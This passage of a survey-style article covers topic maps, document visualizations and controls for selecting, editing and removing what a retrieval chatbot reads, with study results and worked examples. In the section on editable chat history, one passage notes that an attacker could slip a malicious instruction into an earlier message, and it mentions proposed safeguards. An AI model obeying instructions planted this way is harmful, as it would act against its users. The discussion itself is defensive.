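W(company) = 200 × log(1 + 10,000/4,000) ≈ 251

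W(campaign) = 90 × log(1 + 10,000/120) ≈ 399

"Campaign" gets a higher weight than "company", although "company" appears more than twice as often. The formula is less effective at reducing the weight of the most common words. If "the" made up 5% of every cluster, its weight in this one would be 500 × log 2, or about 347, well above the weight of "company". It helps to remove such words beforehand, as Grootendorst did for two of his three test collections.

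Grootendorst compared BERTopic with other models by topic coherence, a score from −1 to 1 that is high when a topic's top words tend to occur together. On about 16,000 newsgroup posts, BERTopic averaged 0.166 and LDA 0.058. One other model scored higher, at 0.192. Grootendorst treats these scores as only an indication of quality, because people disagree about which topics make sense. He also cites research suggesting that coherence may not match human judgment for newer kinds of topic model.

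A list such as "campaign, launch, audience" still leaves the user to guess what the cluster is about. In *HINTs*, Lee and Ma (2024) instead used GPT-3.5 to write labels for a system that joins a document map to a chatbot. The system places small clusters inside larger ones. For the smallest clusters, they gave the model a summary of each document, and it wrote a noun phrase. Larger clusters could hold thousands of documents, too many for one prompt, so they gave the model the labels of the inner clusters and a random sample of summaries, with at least one from each inner cluster. They added the sample because the inner labels alone had not produced meaningful results. The label of a large cluster therefore depends partly on which documents are sampled.

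### Four ways to draw a collection

The same topics can produce very different pictures, depending on what the designer uses position and area to show.

| Display | What the layout shows | What it hides or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot, as in topicwizard | Similar documents mostly lie close together | Distances between groups and the spread within them |
| Treemap, as in TopicSifter | Larger rectangles hold more documents | Documents that don't fit in the rectangle |
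| Network, as in TopicViz | Documents lie nearer to topics they contain more of | Different mixtures of topics can land in the same place |
| Filled area with one mark per document, as in HINTs | Every document appears inside its cluster | Documents on either side of a border may be unrelated |

In topicwizard's scatterplot, a dot's position comes from UMAP and its colour from the document's main topic, so a blue dot may appear among red ones. The document could be a borderline case worth a closer look, though a user might take the mismatch for an error.

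*TopicSifter* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes a treemap for finding every document relevant to a subject. Each topic has a rectangle with its top ten words above a grid of small squares that stand for documents. The rectangle's colour ranges from green for relevant topics to red for irrelevant ones. If there isn't room for all the documents, the software shows those closest to the topic. This makes the topic look more coherent and hides its least typical documents, which may be the ones that don't belong there.

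TopicViz draws topics as magnets around the edge of the screen, each pulling on the documents between them. With two magnets 10 centimetres apart, a document that is 70% the first topic and 30% the second settles about 3 centimetres from the first. With more magnets, the position becomes ambiguous. A document split evenly between two opposite topics lands in the centre of the ring, and so does one that contains a little of every topic. The user can tell the two documents apart by dragging a magnet and watching which one follows.

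HINTs orders its documents so that each cluster stays together, then lays them along a winding curve that fills the middle of the screen. Every document gets a mark, and larger clusters take up more space. When a user splits a cluster, its parts stay within the old area, so the rest of the map doesn't move. One drawback is that documents far apart in the order can end up side by side, because the curve folds back on itself. A ring around the map shows keywords, such as people and organizations, and highlights those that appear in the selected documents.

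### Where maps mislead

Some distortion is unavoidable in a flat picture. Suppose four documents are all equally different from one another. Three can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but no point on the page is one side length away from all three corners. If the software draws the four as a square instead, documents at opposite corners appear about 1.4 times as far apart as those that share a side. Documents that share a side are then false neighbours, since they are no more alike than the diagonal pairs. A real collection has thousands of documents and many more such conflicts.

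UMAP and an older method, t-SNE, resolve these conflicts mainly by keeping close neighbours together and distorting larger distances. The gap between two clusters on the screen is therefore poor evidence of how different their subjects are, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpreted such gaps as meaningful. The size of a cluster on the screen can also mislead. In an example from *t-viSNE* (2020), three artificial clusters had different spreads, but t-SNE drew them at roughly the same size. On a map of workplace documents, a varied set of memos could look as uniform as a set of near-duplicate invoices.

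t-SNE can also hide clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites tests on real datasets in which t-SNE failed to show well-separated groups, even after researchers tuned its settings. The paper also cites evidence from genetics that t-SNE and UMAP often misrepresent which data points are neighbours.

Redrawing a map does not always show a user that its patterns are misleading. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets, with the same settings and different random starting points. On one artificial dataset, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. On another, which came from a single featureless cloud of points, the map hardly changed but always showed dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise.

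They suggest two remedies. The software can place each point at its median position across many runs, and it can add a little random noise to the data before each run so that fragile patterns disappear. Noise of 1 to 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on the usual measures of quality, while larger amounts damaged fine detail. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these pictures help people draw better conclusions.

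The map and its topics also depend on settings. By default, UMAP considers 15 neighbours for each point. A smaller number tends to break the map into small, separate groups, and a larger one gives more weight to the overall layout. Another setting controls how tightly points may pack together, so the tightness of a cluster is partly the designer's choice. So is the number of topics. With too few, Kim, Choi and colleagues note, one topic might combine "apple, mac, fruit", and a user who wanted only the computers could neither accept nor reject the whole topic.

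A wrong or vague label can mislead users more than a misplaced dot, because they use the labels to decide which clusters to open. In a 2016 news collection, HINTs produced the labels "Controversies and Challenges" and "Concerns and Controversies in the United States", which could cover almost anything. Someone collecting articles about that year's presidential election would have had to open both clusters to learn that they were relevant. The manager could similarly miss the launch report if its cluster were labeled "Product development".

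The launch report might belong there anyway. It could be 55% about the product and 45% about marketing, and a map that gives each document one place doesn't show the smaller share. TopicSifter assigns each document to its strongest topic. When Kim, Choi and colleagues applied it to transcripts of TED talks, a talk that "urges designers to think big" ended up in a topic about money, although it was highly relevant to someone looking for art and technology. An interface could reduce this problem by showing a document's second topic, as topicwizard does when a user opens a document.

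HDBSCAN can leave outliers without a topic, such as a memo that cancels a campaign and resembles nothing else in the collection. This makes sense for describing the collection, since one memo is not a theme, but the manager may need that memo more than anything in the marketing cluster. Assigning it to the nearest cluster would put it on the map under a label that doesn't describe it. A separate area for unsorted documents would be more accurate, but users would have to look through it without topics to guide them.

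### Correcting the topics

Users who notice a mistake can sometimes correct the topic model. The simplest correction is to rename a topic. In a TopicViz scenario, a newcomer to linguistics doesn't recognize the topic "morphology", works out from words such as "suffix" that it concerns parts of words, and renames it "subwords". Renaming leaves the documents where they are. The new name helps the newcomer, but a colleague who knows the field might find it harder to understand.

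TopicViz users can also rearrange the topics and delete documents from the view. For example, they can drag the relevant topics to one corner and the rest to the opposite corner, which spreads the documents along a line between them. They can then delete the documents nearest the irrelevant topics. Users could not retrain the model. Eisenstein and colleagues illustrated these actions with imagined users rather than an experiment.

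TopicSifter went further by using people's judgments to search again. Users can vote topics and documents up or down and list words that they want, don't want or consider meaningless. After each round, the software gives every document a new score:

new score = α × old score + β × similarity to wanted material − γ × similarity to unwanted material

The constants α, β and γ weight a document's old score, its similarity to the wanted material and its similarity to the unwanted material. The document stays in the selection if its new score is above a threshold. With α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.04, a document with an old score of 0.10, a similarity of 0.08 to the wanted material and 0.30 to the unwanted gets a new score of 0.07 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.05. It stays even though it is more similar to what the user rejected. The talk about designers stayed in the selection after a vote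 against the money topic for the same reason.

Kim, Choi and colleagues compared votes on documents with votes on whole topics by simulating users who wanted the baseball and hockey posts in a collection of nearly 20,000. The simulated users cast two votes per round for ten rounds. In the table, precision is the share of selected posts that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant posts that were selected.

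| Votes in each round | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents up | 79.8% | 66.7% |
| Two topics up | 67.0% | 82.7% |
| Two documents down | 82.5% | 59.6% |
| Two topics down | 88.0% | 41.5% |
| One document up, one down | 79.4% | 66.9% |
| One topic up, one down | 80.8% | 75.4% |

Voting for whole topics found more of the relevant posts than voting for single documents. But rejecting whole topics lost more than half of the relevant posts, which suggests that users should be more careful about removing a topic than about adding one. The best balance came from doing one of each. The simulated users never made a mistake, because the software read the correct categories from the dataset. Real users would have to judge a topic from ten words and a few documents. The researchers also tuned the constants separately for each strategy, so the comparison shows each at its best.

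Sometimes a correction requires knowing how the software processed the text. In one TopicSifter example, a marketer looking for tweets about travel gets tweets about internships. The software had shortened "international" to "intern", so it couldn't tell the two words apart. She can remove the topic by telling the software to ignore "intern", but it then ignores "international" as well.

Fang and colleagues built a system in which users can add, remove or reorder a topic's words, remove a document from a topic, merge two topics or split one. The underlying model assigns each word in each document to a topic at random, with some topics more likely than others, and a user's correction changes those probabilities. Suppose a word in a memo has weights of 6 for marketing, 3 for finance and 1 for staffing. If the user removes the memo from marketing, the first weight becomes 0, and the word has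 a 75% chance of going to finance and a 25% chance of going to staffing, ignoring the small chance of a new topic. The memo stays in the collection and moves to another topic.

The system also keeps every version of the model in a tree. Users can return to an earlier version, try a different correction and compare the results. An older system replaced the model after each update, so one bad correction could spoil an hour's work.

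In a study of 20 people who were new to topic modelling, each participant used the full system on one collection and a reduced version on another. The reduced version had no history, suggested words or topic labels. One collection was Reddit posts about online teaching, and the other was tweets about the 2021 UN climate conference. Average satisfaction with the tweet topics was 4.0 out of 5 with the full system and 3.2 with the reduced one, a statistically significant difference. For the Reddit posts, the averages were 4.2 and 3.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. Participants removed words 554 times but documents only 81 times. Eleven of the 20 said the labels for some topics were totally irrelevant, although an older algorithm, not a language model, wrote these labels.

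Satisfaction does not establish that the topics were better. The researchers also had two specialists use the system on their own material. One studied patents and wanted to sort 2,607 of them into existing categories. At first, only 30% of the top ten documents in each category belonged there. After she corrected the topics, 96% did. The increase somewhat overstates the improvement, because she kept correcting until the top five documents in each category looked right, so she had already worked on half of the documents in the final check. The check also did not count relevant patents that were further down the list or in the wrong category.

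The other specialist studied tutors who find work through online platforms. She ended up with 16 relevant topics, compared with 11 from an uncorrected LDA model. But two of the LDA topics were missing from hers, so correcting a model can also remove themes. She went through 16 versions of the model and the patent researcher went through 23, which is far more work than most people would do to check a chatbot's answer. Each update took about 14 seconds with 9,000 tweets and 34 seconds with 20,000.

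The more recent topicwizard focuses on helping people understand a topic model before they rely on it. It works with many kinds of topic model and has separate maps for topics, words and documents. When a user opens a document, topicwizard highlights the words most relevant to its topics, so the user can check whether a topic fits. Users can rename topics but, as Kardos and colleagues acknowledge, can't compare two models or view topics within topics.

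### A document map joined to a chatbot

HINTs lets users ask a chatbot about documents they pick from a map. For example, a user might search for "US presidential election", and HINTs highlights the matching documents across the clusters. The user can raise a similarity threshold to remove weaker matches, open or split clusters, and read document summaries. Users can click on documents or add a whole list at once to insert them into the chatbot's prompt, as summaries or full text.

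The chatbot receives the text of the documents and not the picture, which avoids a known weakness of language models. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of 48 papers, describes them as having a poor sense of spatial layout, so a question about "the cluster at the top left" could easily go wrong.

Lee and Ma tested HINTs with 12 graduate students in data visualization. Each student had up to an hour to outline the main topics in a part of the field they didn't know well, using a collection of visualization papers. Six used HINTs, and six used an ordinary RAG chatbot without a map. Experts scored the outlines for breadth and accuracy.

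The scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but the students without a map rated their own performance higher. Lee and Ma interpret this as overconfidence. Those students had no direct access to the papers, so they tested the chatbot with trick questions or against what they already knew, and trusted it more when it passed. The students with the map could see clusters they hadn't had time to explore. They mostly said they would use more time to investigate further subtopics, whereas the other group mostly wanted to verify what they had.

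This is encouraging for maps, because the manager lacks an awareness of what is missing. Students with the map also found it easier to decide what to do next, while some of the others asked for a list of subtopics, became absorbed in one and forgot the rest. But with six people per group, the study could detect only a very large difference in quality, and the map may not be the only cause of these results. HINTs also let students read document summaries and choose what the chatbot received, and a plain list with the same features might have had a similar effect. The map group also felt more pressed for time, which could have lowered their confidence by itself.

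HINTs also didn't show which of the inserted documents the chatbot had used, and participants asked for links from its answers back to the map.

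## Selecting, removing and editing what the model reads

A manager who finds the missing launch report on a map still has to give it to the model. They could add it for one answer or keep it in the context for the rest of the conversation. They could also tell the chatbot to prefer finished campaigns to plans from now on, or remove the outdated January budget from the collection so that nobody retrieves it again. These corrections may each take only a click or two, but they differ in what the software stores, whom the change affects and how easily someone can undo it.

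| Reach of the correction | What the software stores | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | A list of chosen passages | The person asking | Change the selection and answer again |
| The rest of the conversation | Changed context or rewritten messages | The person asking and anyone who reads the conversation | Restore an earlier version, if the software kept one |
| Later questions | A memory or preference in an account | The account holder | Delete it, and often the material it came from |
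| The shared collection | Changed text, or one file fewer | Everyone who searches the collection | Restore the old text or file and index it again |

How widely a correction should apply depends on the reason for it. Next year's marketing plan is the wrong document for a question about past campaigns, but it should stay in the collection because a colleague may need it. The January budget is out of date for every user, so it needs to be corrected in the collection itself.

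### Selecting passages for one answer

*Symbiotic RAG* (2025) describes a prototype that lets users select passages on the source pages. The software first converts every document to PDF. One model finds the paragraphs, tables, figures, formulas and other blocks on each page, and other models convert them to text. Each block becomes a passage, and the software records its position on the page. According to the paper, two popular open-source converters lose the exact position because they merge blocks and split them again.

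When the user asks a question, the search returns five passages and GPT-4o writes a first answer. The passages appear in a table in the chat. Clicking a passage opens its page in a viewer beside the chat, with a dashed purple outline around the passage. The user can also read the heading above it and the surrounding paragraphs.

Another click selects or deselects the passage. Selected passages get a yellow border and appear in a staging area, grouped by document. The user can collect passages from several documents there, then click a button to regenerate the answer with the selected passages in the prompt. An "All" tab opens every document in the collection, including those the search missed. The manager could use it to find the launch report, select its table of results, leave out the plans and regenerate the answer.

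These selections don't change the documents, and the user can undo them with another click. They can also be used after the chatbot has answered. On the prototype's separate screen for writing reports, users drag passages from the staging area into the sections of an outline, and a language model drafts the text.

The prototype also records user activity, including questions, clicks, selections, page turns and ratings. In one version, a language model summarizes these records as a description of what the user seems to want, and the software adds the description to the search query. A passage the user chose for one answer can therefore affect later searches. The researchers also tried adding the raw records, but the search then kept returning passages whose text was already in the records.

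### How far users and the search disagree

To compare the user's choices with the search results, the researchers defined a distance:

D = 1 − |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

H is the set of passages that the user selected, and R is the set that the search retrieved. The numerator is the number of passages in both sets, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. D is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no passages.

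If both sets have five passages and share one, they contain nine different passages between them, so D = 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. If they share three, they contain seven different passages, and D = 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

Nine people evaluated the prototype. Three computer scientists used it on 30 papers about RAG, three geologists on 30 reports about zinc, and three undergraduates on materials from a web development course. Each person held five conversations using each of three search methods and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Plain search picked the passages most similar to the question. Search by type did this separately for text, tables, figures and other kinds of block, then merged the results. The third method added the summaries of user behaviour to the query.

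| Setting | Plain search | Search by type | Search with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | D 0.85, satisfaction 2.47 | D 0.78, satisfaction 3.13 | D 0.52, satisfaction 4.13 |
| Geological reports | D 0.92, satisfaction 2.13 | D 0.83, satisfaction 2.93 | D 0.61, satisfaction 3.93 |
| Education | D 0.88, satisfaction 1.80 | D 0.81, satisfaction 2.67 | D 0.58, satisfaction 3.67 |

If users had always selected five passages, these averages would mean that the plain search picked about one of the same passages and the search that used summaries picked about three. This suggests that plain similarity often missed what people wanted, even when they knew the field as well as the geologists did.

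However, D combines two faults. A user who keeps two of the five retrieved passages and adds none gets D = 1 − 2/5, or 0.60. Another who keeps all five and adds seven that the search missed gets D = 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58. The distances are almost the same, but the first search returned too much and the second returned too little. A missing launch report is a more serious problem for the manager than an unneeded plan, because the manager can see the plan in the list. An evaluation could separate the two faults by reporting the share of retrieved passages that users rejected and the share of selected passages that the search had missed.

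The sample is also very small. Three people per setting held 15 conversations with each method, so one unusually critical person could noticeably shift an average. The evaluators asked the same questions with every method, so by the last method they had already seen many of the passages. They alternated between methods in random order to reduce this effect, but the researchers acknowledge that this didn't eliminate it.

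A more basic problem is that people chose passages after seeing the search results. Selecting a suggested passage takes a click or two, but finding a different one means opening and reading documents, so people may have settled for suggestions that were good enough. This would make D too low for all three methods. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking specialists to mark the relevant passages before any search.

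The method that used summaries may have had another advantage, because its queries described what the user had already clicked on and selected. It could score well by returning more of the same, which helps someone exploring one subject in depth but could make it harder to discover a different one. The evaluation can't distinguish results that better matched the user's needs from results that repeated the user's earlier choices.

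The paper's results also don't show how much selection itself helped, because the table compares search methods and the researchers didn't measure whether answers became more accurate after users changed the context. The paper claims higher satisfaction than with ChatGPT and Claude but includes neither in its table. In interviews, evaluators praised being able to put chosen passages in the prompt and to examine source documents, which one description called "game-changing".

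The researchers also followed one student's conversation, which began with basic questions and ended with questions that used the right technical terms. They take this as evidence that open access to the documents helps people who don't yet know what to ask. But the student may have learned the terms from the chatbot's answers, and in that case would have made the same progress without selecting anything.

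### Removing unwelcome evidence

D treats the user's selection as correct by definition. Suppose the search returns an email reporting that the spring launch missed its sales target. If the manager, preparing for a board meeting, leaves the email out, the new answer could describe a successful launch. Every sentence and citation in it may be correct, but the board would get a false picture. D would count the email as a retrieval mistake, and the manager might rate the answer five out of five. A search that learned from this choice would be less likely to return such emails in future.

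Software can't easily recognize the problem, because users remove bad news with the same click as an outdated budget, and the difference is in their reason. A colleague can check whether a newer budget replaced the January one, since that is a fact about the document, but there is no reason to doubt the email just because it makes the launch look bad. People can also filter out bad news without meaning to, since a passage that contradicts what they expect may seem irrelevant.

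Several safeguards could make these removals easier to notice. The software can keep removed passages on screen in grey, with a button to restore them. It can show the old answer beside the new one, so the manager sees that the missed target is gone, and it can ask for a brief reason for the removal. If the manager sends the answer to the board, a list of the removed passages should go with it, because the board never saw the original context.

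Asking users for a reason every time they remove a passage would slow down those who are only clearing away duplicates. It makes more sense to ask when someone is about to share the answer, or when the removed passage contradicts a sentence in it. A determined user could still copy the answer into another document without the list of removed passages, but these measures would help people who removed evidence without thinking about the effect.

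### Editing the conversation

Removing a document doesn't remove what the model has already written about it. *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) explains that most chat software sends the model the whole conversation with each new message. If an earlier answer called the spring launch "upcoming" because of next year's plan, the model will still read that sentence after the manager removes the plan from the context. The manager can write "the launch has already happened", but then the conversation contains both statements.

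Barry and Hines call this build-up of outdated and contradictory text context pollution. Existing chatbots only partly address it. Gemini and Duck.ai let users edit their latest message. ChatGPT and Claude let them edit an earlier one, which starts a new branch of the conversation. These chatbots keep the old branch, so users can easily undo the edit, but they have to keep track of several versions, and any mistakes before the edited message remain.

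*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023), an early prototype for more direct control, shows each part of a conversation as an object that the user can hide, edit or delete. Hidden objects turn grey and stay on the screen, but the model no longer receives them. Users can also add their own objects, which would let the manager type in a fact that no document contains. Users can drag objects to try different orders, which matters because language models use some parts of a long text better than others.

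The model can also summarize several objects into one. The user can edit the summary, or click on it to bring back the original messages and check whether it leaves out anything important. The canvas can show several conversations side by side, and users can drag an object from one to another. The software copies the object "by reference", which in programming usually means that both conversations point to the same object. If so, a mistaken edit in one conversation would also change the other.

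The main advantage of this design is that the screen shows what the model will read. But Huang and colleagues left user studies to future work, so it is unclear whether people would bother to manage a long conversation piece by piece.

Barry and Hines instead let users describe the change in ordinary language and have the model make it. The user switches to an "Edit History" mode and types an instruction. The software then gives the model the whole conversation with the instruction, and the model returns a new version that replaces the old one:

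T′ = f(T, e)

In one task that the researchers gave participants, the user asks about Ireland's GDP in 2021 and then about its largest categories, but meant to ask about Iceland in 2022. In a normal chat, two corrections would follow the Irish figures. In "Edit History" mode, the user gives an instruction and the model rewrites the earlier questions and answers as if the user had asked about Iceland in 2022 from the start.

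Seventeen people tried both modes on three scripted tasks: correcting an earlier mistake, adding a constraint and removing a digression. They answered five questions about each conversation on a seven-point scale. On average, they found the edited conversations cleaner and clearer, felt more confident that the chatbot would follow the corrections, found corrections easier to make and were less inclined to start again. All five differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), and 15 of the 17 said they were likely to use the feature.

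These results show that people liked the feature, but not that it led to better answers. The instructions told participants when to use "Edit History", so they knew which mode was new. Participants rated whether the conversation was free of outdated information, which is what the feature removes, and how confident they were in future answers, which they never saw. The significance tests treated each participant's three tasks as independent pairs of ratings, but one person's ratings are likely to be similar, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. Fifteen participants worked in research or software development, and most used chatbots every day.

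The researchers also compared one pair of conversations for each task. They counted tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and classified a token as obsolete if a later correction had replaced the message it was in.

| Task | Tokens in normal chat | Obsolete share | Tokens after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake | 422 | 56% | 169 |
| Add a constraint | 608 | 58% | 479 |
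| Remove a digression | 712 | 92% | 66 |

The edited conversations had no obsolete tokens because the method replaces old messages instead of correcting them in later ones. Three short examples can't show how much outdated text accumulates in ordinary use. Shorter conversations leave the model less to read on later turns, but rewriting takes longer as a conversation grows because the model has to regenerate the whole text.

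Some participants worried about losing useful information, because the prototype overwrites digressions that seem pointless now but may contain an idea the user wants later. Participants asked for a version history and a view that marks what changed. Barry and Hines suggest both, along with previews and an undo button. They also advise against editable conversations where the law or an audit requires a permanent record.

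A rewritten conversation can also stop matching its sources. The prototype's editing prompt contains the conversation and the user's instruction, but no documents. If a retrieval-augmented chatbot worked the same way, the model could change "the campaign will start in May" to "the campaign started in May" and keep the citation to the marketing plan, which wouldn't support the new sentence. Editing a retrieved passage directly would be worse, because the model would cite the manager's words as if they came from the plan.

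To prevent this, the software could keep the user's additions separate from the documents. A note reading "The launch took place in May", with the manager's name and the date, gives the model the same information without altering the plan. If an edit changes an answer's meaning, the software should also run the search again and remove the old citations until it has checked them. It could label rewritten messages so that later readers know the chatbot didn't originally write them in that form.

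Editable history also creates a security problem, because someone could insert a malicious instruction into an earlier message, where the user is unlikely to look for it. Barry and Hines mention that users could also load conversations from other chatbots, which would bring in text they may never have read closely. They propose limits on what edits can change and a record of where each piece of text came from, but their prototype doesn't address these risks.

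### Correcting what a chatbot remembers

Some chatbots retrieve information about the user as well as documents. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can also use remembered details to write web search queries. An old memory that the manager handles only European campaigns could narrow a marketing search before it returns any documents.

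In January 2026, ChatGPT began listing past chats that it used to answer a question, according to release notes quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. The feature was available to Plus and Pro subscribers. In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced Memory Sources for all ChatGPT models. When remembered information shapes an answer, a "Sources" control below the answer can show which memories, chats, files or emails contributed. Users can open these sources, correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark a source as relevant or not relevant.

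Mint, an Indian business newspaper, gives the example of a marketing lead who prefers punchy copy but keeps getting formal drafts. She opens the sources and finds a preference from a campaign brief she worked on eight months earlier. She deletes it and tells ChatGPT to remember her new preference. Without the list of sources, she would have had to guess which of many old conversations had led to the formal drafts.

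But OpenAI cautions that the list may show only some of the most relevant past chats, not all of those that ChatGPT searched and used. A user who corrects every visible source may therefore miss the one that affected the answer. The manager can partly check whether personalization played a role by asking the same question in a temporary chat. If the manager chooses the "Unpersonalized" option before starting the chat, ChatGPT doesn't use existing memories or custom instructions for personalization. A very different answer would suggest that personalization played a part, although answers can also vary by chance.

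Removing a memory is harder than changing a selection because the same information may be stored in several places. OpenAI's help page describes what each control does.

| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log for up to 30 days |
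| Delete a chat | The conversation disappears | Any separate memory saved from it |
| Delete the memory summary and turn memory off | ChatGPT deletes the remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnect an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Past chats that used its content |

To remove a fact completely, users have to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and anything else that contains it, including archived chats. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, argues that most people never do this, but gives no figures. Keeping the underlying material helps if the deletion was a mistake, because the manager can still find the original conversation. Some plans also include a version history for saved memories.

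The software can change memories too. In June 2026, OpenAI added a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, which users can read and correct. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that ChatGPT also revises its memories over time, for instance so that it doesn't treat a past trip as a future one. This could save the manager from updating the memory of the spring launch by hand after it happens. But ChatGPT may also later change text that a user approved, so users have a reason to recheck important corrections.

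Memories normally affect only the person who owns the account. Rojas, citing OpenAI's documentation, notes that colleagues in the same business workspace don't share memories. The manager's correction therefore won't help a colleague who asks the same question, and a wrong memory can mislead that colleague only if the manager passes on the answer. ChatGPT leaves Memory Sources out of shared conversations to protect privacy, so the colleague would not see which personal details had shaped the answer. A short statement that the answer was personalized would warn the colleague without revealing those details.

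### Preferring certain websites

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people choose, in the search settings, websites that they want to see more prominently. On 27 May 2026, Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its conversational search (*New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*). Links to the chosen sites now carry a "Preferred" label in generated answers.

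In October 2026, Google appeared to be testing a "Source preferences" button in AI Mode, in the sidebar that lists an answer's citations. The button opens the user's list of preferred sites, where they can add or remove one (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources*). Schwartz relied on a video that one user had posted and couldn't see the button himself, so the test may have been small.

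The button would put the control next to the evidence that prompted the user to change something, as Memory Sources does. But it wouldn't necessarily change what the model reads. Google's documentation for website owners says preferred sites are more likely to appear in Top Stories, a group of news links in ordinary search, but for AI Mode and AI Overviews it mentions only the label. A user who adds a trusted newspaper and asks again might therefore get the same answer with a label on one of the links.

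The control is also too coarse to repair most bad answers. Users can choose a whole site or a subdomain but not a section of a site, and they can't use the list to exclude an article that misled the model. Being unable to exclude articles does limit the damage from selective deletion. In TechWyse's *Google's Head of Search Says Personalization and Preferred Sources Can Boost Small*, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, responds to the worry that people will see only what they agree with by pointing out that the feature adds a trusted source beside the default results instead of removing them.

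Even so, people may read only the labelled links. Google reports that users are twice as likely to click a preferred source, which is unsurprising because they chose sites they already liked. Users can undo a preference by removing the site from their list.

### Correcting the shared collection

Correcting an error in the collection, such as a misread zinc concentration in a geology document, can save every later user from the same error. *Symbiotic RAG* includes screens where reviewers check the text that software extracted from scanned pages. They can redraw the boundary of a block, correct misread handwriting, fix table cells, or rewrite the description of a figure or formula.

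When a user edits a passage, the software should compute a new embedding and update the search index. Otherwise, the model would read the new text, but the search would still rank the passage by the old text. The software should also do this when someone undoes the edit.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose software extracts 100 tables and gets ten wrong. A reviewer repairs eight of these but damages two of the 90 that were right. The collection now has four wrong tables instead of ten, but those four may look more trustworthy because a person has approved them. The prototype also lets reviewers approve tables in batches, which saves time but makes errors easier to miss. The researchers didn't report the collection's accuracy before and after review.

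Deleting a document can do more damage than editing it wrongly. If a new employee mistakes the launch report for a duplicate and deletes it, it will be missing from all later searches and from any new map the software draws. The next manager can't notice the mistake by inspecting the context, because the report won't appear there. If the employee had only left the report out of a personal selection, the mistake would have affected one answer.

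For this reason, a button for removing a passage from an answer should not also remove the file from the collection. The software could propose shared changes to the document's owner or a second reviewer. It could also keep the original file and page image, show who changed what and why, and let people return to an earlier version, as Fang and colleagues' tree of topic models does. Marking the January budget as replaced by the March one would be better than deleting it, because someone may later need to know what the company planned in January. The search could then prefer the March budget unless the question concerns the earlier plan.

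Restoring a document doesn't correct the answers that people received while it was missing or wrong. A board might already have used one of them to set next year's budget. If the software records which passages went into each answer, it can find the affected answers and notify the people who asked. Those people would still have to trace any copies they had pasted into slides or emails.

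## How changing the documents changes the answer

A user who removes a document and asks again may get a different answer, but the removal isn't necessarily the reason. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question with the same documents can produce different answers. If the answer stays the same, the document may still have influenced the original answer, because another one in the context could contain the same information.

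### Testing one document at a time

The leave-one-out test removes one passage from the retrieved context, keeps everything else the same and compares the results. A user can do this by reading the answers with and without the passage. Software that has access to the model's probabilities can instead measure how likely the original answer was in each case. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the formula:

influence of passage i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

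A passage's influence on the original answer is the log of the ratio of that answer's probability with the passage in the context to its probability without it. Suppose a manager asks when the spring launch took place. The answer "12 May" has a probability of 0.60 with the launch report in the context and 0.03 without it, so the report's influence is log(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. A passage's influence is 0 if removing it makes no difference, and negative if removing it makes the answer more likely.

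The test takes one run of the model with the full context and one more for each passage, so ten passages require 11 runs. For very long contexts, according to *AttriBoT*, this can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the answer, so the paper develops approximations that need less.

Comparing one answer from each version of the context is unreliable. Suppose the model gives the right date 70% of the time, whether or not the canteen menu is in the context. If the manager asks once with the menu and once without it, the chance that exactly one answer is right is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so the menu would often seem to have changed the answer. Asking ten times each way is more informative, because a change from nine right answers to one would be strong evidence that the passage mattered, while a change from seven to six would mean very little.

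Researchers often avoid random variation by making the model pick the most probable next word every time, which is called greedy decoding. But if two dates have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, almost any change to the prompt could reverse their order. Removing an unrelated passage is a useful comparison, because if that also changes the answer, the answer was already unstable. Software could run 20 tests in the background when a user clicks on a doubtful sentence, since few people would run them by hand.

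### When two documents repeat the same mistake

Suppose the launch moved from 5 May to 12 May, and the context contains the launch report with the new date and two emails with the old one. The chance of the wrong answer might be as follows.

| Documents in the context | Chance that the model answers "5 May" |
|---|---|
| Launch report and both emails | 95% |
| Launch report and either email | 90% |
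| Launch report alone | 5% |

Removing either email alone lowers the chance of the wrong date by only 5 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 90 points and usually corrects the answer. A leave-one-out test would therefore make both emails look harmless.

A Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit more sensibly. It is the average change a document makes across every order in which the documents could be added. If the report is always present, whichever email is added first raises the chance of the wrong date by 85 percentage points, and the other raises it by 5. Each email comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 45 points. But ten passages can form 1,024 combinations, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. The paper also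 calls it unrealistic to assume that retrieved documents are independent, because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

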